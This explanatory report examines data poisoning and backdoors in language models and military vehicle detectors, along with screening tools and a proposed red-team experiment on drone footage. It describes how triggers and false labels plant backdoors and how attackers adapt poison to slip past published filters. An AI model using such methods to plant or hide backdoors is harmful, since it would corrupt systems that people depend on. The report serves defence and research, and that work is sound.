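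Souly and colleagues chose gibberish, a fairly harmless behaviour, because they could measure it without further training. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models, or for behaviours such as writing insecure code, which earlier researchers had found harder to plant. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether their backdoors remain after the later training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. In a smaller experiment, more training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that switched the model from English to German.

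An outside attacker would also have to get the documents into the dataset. Anthropic considers this a greater obstacle than the number of documents, since an attacker who could guarantee that one web page would be included could make that page longer.

The experiment measured how much poisoned data it takes to affect a model, but not whether a filter would find that data. A long run of random tokens is probably among the easier kinds of poison to catch. An attacker who wanted a model to misread intelligence reports would write more plausible text.

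### The military vehicle test

Liezenga and colleagues built their own dataset at TNO because large public collections of military images are scarce. It contains 1,456 images with 2,438 objects labelled as civilian cars, military trucks or military tanks. The images come from public sources and mostly show large vehicles seen from the ground.

The researchers further trained two ready-made detectors, both versions of YOLO, on these pictures. In the poisoned pictures, they blended a small patch into the top left corner and changed the labels to "military truck". The attack succeeded when the trained detector misclassified a patched test picture as a truck. They tried nine patch sizes and several shares of poisoned pictures, and the table gives the highest success rate for each share. The accuracy scores, out of 100, combine how many of the vehicles a detector finds with how many of its answers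 are right.

| Training pictures poisoned | Highest attack success | Accuracy on clean pictures | Accuracy of the same detector without poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10.0% | 87.9 | 94.9 |
| 30% | 39.4% | 79.9 | 94.9 |
| 40% | 52.2% | 71.5 | 94.2 |

The more successful attacks would be easy to detect. A developer with a correctly labelled test set would notice a drop of 15 or 23 points, and anyone who looked through the training pictures would soon find tanks labelled as trucks.

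The patch may have had little effect. The poisoned detectors were often just as likely to misclassify clean pictures as trucks as they were patched ones, and sometimes more likely. Liezenga and colleagues suspect that the false labels caused most of the errors, which would make the attack closer to crude sabotage than to a backdoor.

Success rates for such attacks can also be misleading. Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2026) point out in *BadDet+* that a detector may report two classes for one object, and the usual measure counts the attack as a success if either is the attacker's. They tested an attack from the same family as TNO's on everyday pictures. Its success rate was above 99% on three detectors, but those detectors still reported the true class for 45% to 76% of the objects. An operator would see a vehicle marked as both "tank" and "car", which is confusing but would hardly hide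 the tank.

Dunnett and colleagues conclude that poisoning the data alone is an unreliable way to plant a backdoor in an object detector. It can still do harm, since one attack made about 98% of the marked objects disappear from one detector's results, though fewer than half from those of the other two. The researchers' own method is more dependable but requires control of the training process, which they consider realistic because developers often outsource training or start from somebody else's model. Screening frames would not stop an attacker who controls training.

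### Why the two studies seem to disagree

| | Language models | Vehicle detectors |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Continue a text | Find and classify objects |
| Training | From scratch, on billions of tokens | Further training of a finished model, on part of a set of 1,456 pictures |
| Attack | A trigger phrase followed by gibberish | A patch and false labels |
| Measure | How much less predictable the text becomes | Share of patched pictures misclassified as trucks |

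The language model's task was probably easier to corrupt than the vehicle detector's. Its trigger was a distinctive phrase, always followed immediately by the behaviour the attacker wanted. The detector had to connect a patch in the corner of the picture with objects elsewhere in it, while most of its training pictures taught it to classify those objects correctly. A rise in unpredictability also cannot be converted into a percentage of misclassified tanks.

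Part of the disagreement, however, arises because one study reports the number of poisoned items and the other reports a percentage. Thirty per cent of 1,456 pictures is 437 and 40% is 582, but the TNO team trained on only part of the set, so it used fewer. Both studies therefore involved a few hundred poisoned items.

For an army with a large archive, it matters a great deal whether poisoning a vehicle detector depends on the share of corrupted frames or their number. If it depends on the share, an attacker who needs 30% of 5 million frames must corrupt 1.5 million, which almost no one could do. If it depends on the number, a few hundred frames might be enough, and one annotator could mislabel those in a week. The TNO researchers used a single dataset of one size, so their results fit both possibilities.

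### A screen that looks for badly rebuilt areas

Liezenga and colleagues also built a screening tool called AutoDetect, which uses a program that compresses a picture and then tries to rebuild it. The program was trained on everyday photographs, so it rebuilds familiar scenes fairly well and a strange patch badly. AutoDetect averages the error over every square of 25 by 25 pixels and finds the square with the largest average. It compares that error with the errors on 99 clean pictures from the same dataset and flags the picture if the error is unusually large.

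On the military pictures, AutoDetect scored 0.941 on the measure that TrojAI used for backdoored models, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. The best of the other methods TNO ran scored 0.902 and took far more computing.

Those results are for patches as large as the squares. With 10-by-10-pixel patches on everyday pictures, AutoDetect scored 0.503, no better than guessing, and it did little better with small patches on the military ones. The attack that succeeded 39.4% of the time also used a 10-by-10-pixel patch. Liezenga and colleagues doubt that such small patches affect a model much, and they may be right if the false labels caused most of the damage. In that case, the army would learn more by comparing labels with pictures than by screening for patches.

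The researchers expect AutoDetect to do poorly against poison without a patch. They did not retrain a detector without the flagged pictures, so it is unknown how much harm the screen would have prevented.

### Fifty thousand false alarms

Half of the pictures in AutoDetect's test were poisoned. If the share in an army's own archive is far smaller, as the army would hope, false alarms could be an even bigger problem there than in the search for backdoored models.

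If a dataset of a million items contains 250 poisoned ones, a screen that catches 90% of poisoned items and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones will flag 225 poisoned items and about 50,000 clean ones.

| Poisoned items in a million | Poisoned items flagged | Clean items flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | 450,000 | 25,000 | 95% |
| 10,000 | 9,000 | 49,500 | 15% |
| 250 | 225 | 49,988 | 0.4% |

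The screen is equally good in all three rows. In the last row, a reviewer would check about 220 clean items for every poisoned one. At a minute each, the review would take about 840 hours, and a reviewer who has just cleared 200 pictures in a row may well clear the next even if it is poisoned. For half of the flags in that row to be right, the screen could wrongly flag only about one clean item in 4,400.

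A second screen helps if it makes different mistakes from the first. If it had the same error rates, worked independently, and checked only what the first one flagged, about 203 poisoned items and 2,500 clean ones would remain flagged, so one flag in 13 would be right. The gain would be smaller if both screens looked for odd pictures, because they would tend to flag the same pictures.

An army could also skip the review and delete everything the screen flags, which would make even a mediocre screen quite useful. The army would lose 5% of its data, which sounds bearable, and only 25 poisoned items would be left. In the language-model experiment, even 100 were too few for the attack to work.

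An attacker who expects a screen to catch 90% of planted items can plant 2,500 so that 250 get through. Having to plant ten times as many items may stop someone with access to a single annotator's account, but not someone who can post automatically on thousands of websites.

The deleted 5% would also contain a disproportionate share of unusual images, because those are what screens flag. The most valuable new frame in an archive may be unusual too, such as the first picture of a truck in striped paint. AutoDetect was best at finding a chessboard patch, because such stark contrast is rare in ordinary scenes, and it might well flag the stripes too. An army that deleted those frames automatically would be helping the enemy's camouflage to work, so it should at least have someone look at flagged pictures from the front before deleting them.

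### Poison that looks ordinary

Some screens fail because no individual item is unusual. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* tested filters on 100 poisoned examples among 5,040 harmless ones, all of which looked like ordinary mathematics training data.

Most of the filters in that 2026 paper found none of the poisoned data. The best scored 0.378 on a scale where 1 means finding all of it and flagging nothing else.

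*Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) reports a poisoning attack on language models that survived all 11 of the data-level defences tried. The main defences had caught several ordinary attacks, so bad filters alone don't explain the failure. But most of the datasets consisted entirely of poisoned examples, which few attackers could arrange, and the researchers did not formally test whether human reviewers would notice a pattern. The effect also depended on the share of poisoned examples, in contrast to the 250-document result. Whether number or share matters may therefore vary with the attack, even among language models.

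*Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer* (Jürß and Liò, 2026), a reply from the University of Cambridge, suggests examining the dataset as a whole. The researchers turned each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, averaged these lists, and subtracted the average for clean answers to the same questions. The result pointed towards the subject that the attacker wanted the model to favour. For one dataset with a hidden bias towards Catholicism, for example, the result was close to the lists for the words "spirituality" and "religion".

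When Jürß and Liò knew which model had written the data, the correlation between the subjects they identified and the real ones was 0.83, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. When they did not know, it fell to 0.46. They too used only fully poisoned datasets, so the method might miss a few hundred bad items in a million. It also cannot identify which items to remove, so an army could use it to reject a supplier's whole delivery but not to clean it. That gives the army another reason to record who supplied what.

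### The strongest recent screen

*TraceGuard* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) starts from the fact that a small group of poisoned items can change a model only if they all push it in the same direction. That common push can leave a pattern across the dataset even when each item looks harmless. For example, the same phrase may recur beside pictures that have little in common, or very similar pictures may have dissimilar captions. TraceGuard measures six such features in collections of captioned pictures, ranks every item by each, and looks for items near the top of several rankings. It automatically sets how much to remove.

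Across 19 attacks, the filter removed an average of 98.4% of the poisoned items and 5.4% of the clean ones, compared with 46.9% and 23.0% for the next best filter. This shows that screening deserves more confidence than the failures above suggest.

The averages hide some problems that would matter to an army:

- At four poisoning rates below 5%, TraceGuard missed the poison from one of the attacks completely. In the example of 250 items in a million, the rate is 0.025%.
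- It removed 5% to 10% of datasets that contained no poison, and 20% of one that mixed several sources, as most military archives do.
- In one case it removed 91% of the poison, yet the attack still succeeded 94% of the time.

In a follow-up to that last case, Li and colleagues removed only the poisoned items that TraceGuard had found, and the attack still succeeded 79% of the time. When they removed all of the poison, it succeeded less than 2% of the time. A model can therefore be unsafe even when the detection rate is high, so developers need to test the model they train on the screened data.

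The researchers also let attackers study TraceGuard and adapt. Hiding an attack weakened it, but not always enough to make it useless. One attack escaped detection almost entirely, but its success rate without screening fell from 87% to 8%. A second attack kept more of its strength. TraceGuard found only 13% of the second attack's poison, and the attack's success rate after screening rose from under 2% to 16%.

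Anthropic calls poisoning "somewhat defense-favored" because the attacker has to commit to the poisoned data before the defender inspects it. An army that keeps its original files can screen them again whenever a better tool appears, and use its version records to identify which models were trained on any poison it finds. But attackers can test their poison against published screens, so keeping at least one unpublished is worthwhile. The army still has to inspect finished models, or train many and combine their votes, to guard against poison that every screen misses.

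### An experiment on realistic military data

None of these results comes from a large archive of drone footage. Liezenga and colleagues call for large, representative military datasets, particularly ones with physical patches in real settings. A ministry that already holds millions of labelled frames could build such a dataset and settle much of the argument about whether manipulated data can be found before training.

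Crews would fix printed patches to real vehicles and film them from drones. Dunnett and colleagues cite evidence that backdoors planted with digital patches work less well when the patch is a physical object, so adding patches digitally would not be enough. One team would then plant poisoned frames in copies of the archive. Another team would screen the copies without knowing which were poisoned, how heavily or by what method. Some copies should be clean, to show how much good data the screening removes from an unpoisoned archive.

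The attacking team should vary the number and the share of poisoned frames separately. It could plant 250, 2,500 and 25,000 poisoned frames in archives of 100,000 and one million frames. If the number matters, the attack will start to work at the same number of poisoned frames in both archives, but if the share matters, the larger archive will need ten times as many. Other copies of the archives should contain false labels without patches, to show whether the patch has any effect.

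Developers would train the same detector on four versions of each poisoned copy: unscreened, screened, with as many frames removed at random as the screen removed, and with exactly the poisoned frames removed. They would count how often the detector misses or misclassifies a patched truck, and record whether it also reports the true class. They would also test it on ordinary vehicles and newly camouflaged ones, in case the screen had deleted frames the detector needed. The attackers would then learn how the screen works and try again.

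Filming the patched vehicles would probably cost more than all the retraining.

| Result | What it would favour |
|---|---|
| A few hundred frames are enough in either archive, and the screens miss them | Stricter control of suppliers, and models and procedures that tolerate bad data |
| A few hundred frames are enough, but the screens find nearly all of them | Protecting every stage, with screening at intake |
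| The attack needs a large share of the archive | Faster and wider sharing, with a limit on how much any one source may supply |

A government that got the first result would have good reason to hide it from its enemies, but equally good reason to share it with the allies and companies that train on the same footage.
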